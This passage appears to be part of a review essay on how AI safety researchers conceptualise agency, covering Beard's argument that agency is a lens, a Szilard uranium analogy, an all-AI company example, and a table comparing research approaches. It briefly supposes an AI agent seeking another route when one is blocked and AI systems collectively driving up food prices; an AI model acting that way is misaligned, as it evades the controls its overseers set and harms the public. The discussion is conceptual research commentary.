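SJ Beard, in *Agency is not a natural kind*, argues that agency is "only a lens through which we view the world". A *natural kind* is a category that reflects how the world is and not just what interests us. Gold is a standard example, while weeds are a standard counterexample because a weed is any plant that a gardener doesn't want. Beard compares agency to the philosopher Derek Parfit's view of personal identity. Parfit thought there is no deep fact about whether you are the same person as a child in an old photograph, beyond facts about how your body, memories and character developed from the child's. "Same person" is a useful summary of those facts, but it may break down in strange cases. "Agent" is likewise a summary of how something makes decisions and acts on them, and it may break down for AI.

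One reader replied that a concept that proves useful in science is as natural as most concepts in biology. Beard partly agrees, and suspects that "natural kind" isn't a natural kind either, so their disagreement may be mostly about words. Beard's practical worry is that people who think of agency as a natural kind tend to treat maximizing utility as its ideal form and every real agent as an imperfect utility maximizer.

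Thinking of something as an agent can be useful even when it isn't one. Beard tells a story, without giving a source, in which the physicist Leo Szilard told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. If too much of it comes together in one place, it reaches critical mass and starts a chain reaction. Imagining that the uranium wanted to reach critical mass made people more careful with it.

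The lens of treating the uranium as if it wanted to reach critical mass is useful here because it helps people identify the danger, although it would lead them to the wrong precautions. If the uranium really wanted to reach critical mass, storing it in separate containers wouldn't be enough, because it would look for a way out. But uranium stays where people put it. An AI agent might look for another route, so the lens could be right about both the danger and the precautions. People can test this by blocking one route to a goal and seeing whether the system tries another.

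Beard thinks the same habit is riskier with AI. Uranium behaves the same however people talk about it, and thinking of it as a mule did not change anyone's physics. But researchers who always imagine AI as pursuing goals may fail to consider other kinds of AI. Their descriptions may also end up in training data, or influence how developers train new systems, and so help produce what they describe.

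The second worry is plausible, because language models easily take on roles and goals from text. But Beard offers no evidence about how large the effect is. One reader also objected that companies will build AI that pursues goals whatever safety researchers call it, because an AI that could run a business by itself would be worth a great deal. Beard answers that market incentives are only part of the explanation, which is true, but they probably have more influence than the vocabulary of safety researchers.

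Others share the worry about narrowness. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) argues that people may look for separate agents because human thinking favours objects with clear borders, and that research should also consider whole systems and interactions. Flint's proposal to stop looking for an "optimizer" inside a system takes this approach, as do accounts of risk that focus on processes.

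*A phylogeny of agents* takes the lens view further. It imagines a company made up entirely of AI systems. One can describe the company as a market, as something that predicts its surroundings, or as a single utility maximizer, and it may count as aligned under one description and misaligned under another. Suppose every AI in the company does exactly what it is told, but together they drive up the price of food. Someone who checked each AI separately would find nothing wrong, and would see the problem only by checking the company as a whole. Both results are correct, because one is about the individual AIs and the other is about the company. But if one description implied that food prices would rise next month and another implied that they would fall, at least one of them would be wrong. So even people who regard agency as only a lens can compare lenses by what they predict.

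### Do the approaches compete?

The approaches have different standards of success, and each has something to show for itself.

| Approach | What would count as success | What it has produced or can point to | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory first | A theorem that tells developers something about the AI they build | Logical induction, and programs that cooperate after reading each other's code | A use in making real AI safer |
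| Particular confusions | A corrigible AI, or one whose knowledge people can read | Time horizons, which track progress without a definition of agency | A solution to either problem |
| Danger first | A trait that predicts harm and that training can remove cheaply | The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer, and evidence of planning inside networks | A demonstration that removing a trait works |
| Lenses | Correct predictions that other descriptions miss | Measures of how much people still influence the economy | Evidence that the predictions come true |

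Some of the results belong in more than one row. The theorems about world models come from the mathematics of ideal agents, but researchers have also tried the method on trained agents, so theory can be tested before superintelligence exists.

The theory-first approach has still fallen furthest short of its aims. *Deconfusion*, a short introduction to the idea, says that the work "hasn't succeeded yet". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares came to feel that their own alignment research had failed, and MIRI now focuses on explaining the risks to others. A theory may be necessary even if the people working on it have run out of ideas.

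Rice and Manheim find wide agreement that AI safety should have a portfolio of approaches, and for most purposes that answers the question. Some researchers can look for a theory of bounded agents while others look for traits that training could remove. A good theory might explain why certain traits occur together, and theorists might learn from experiments which anomalies matter.

The approaches do conflict about what to do in the meantime. *We are confused about agency* points out that people usually make the claim in its title to argue for delaying AI until the mathematics is ready. If safe design requires a theory of agency, developers should wait, because nobody has one, but if it requires only that an AI lack certain dangerous traits, they could go ahead once they had shown that it lacked them. Researchers can divide their work between the approaches, but a company deciding whether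 to train its next model has to act on one view or the other.
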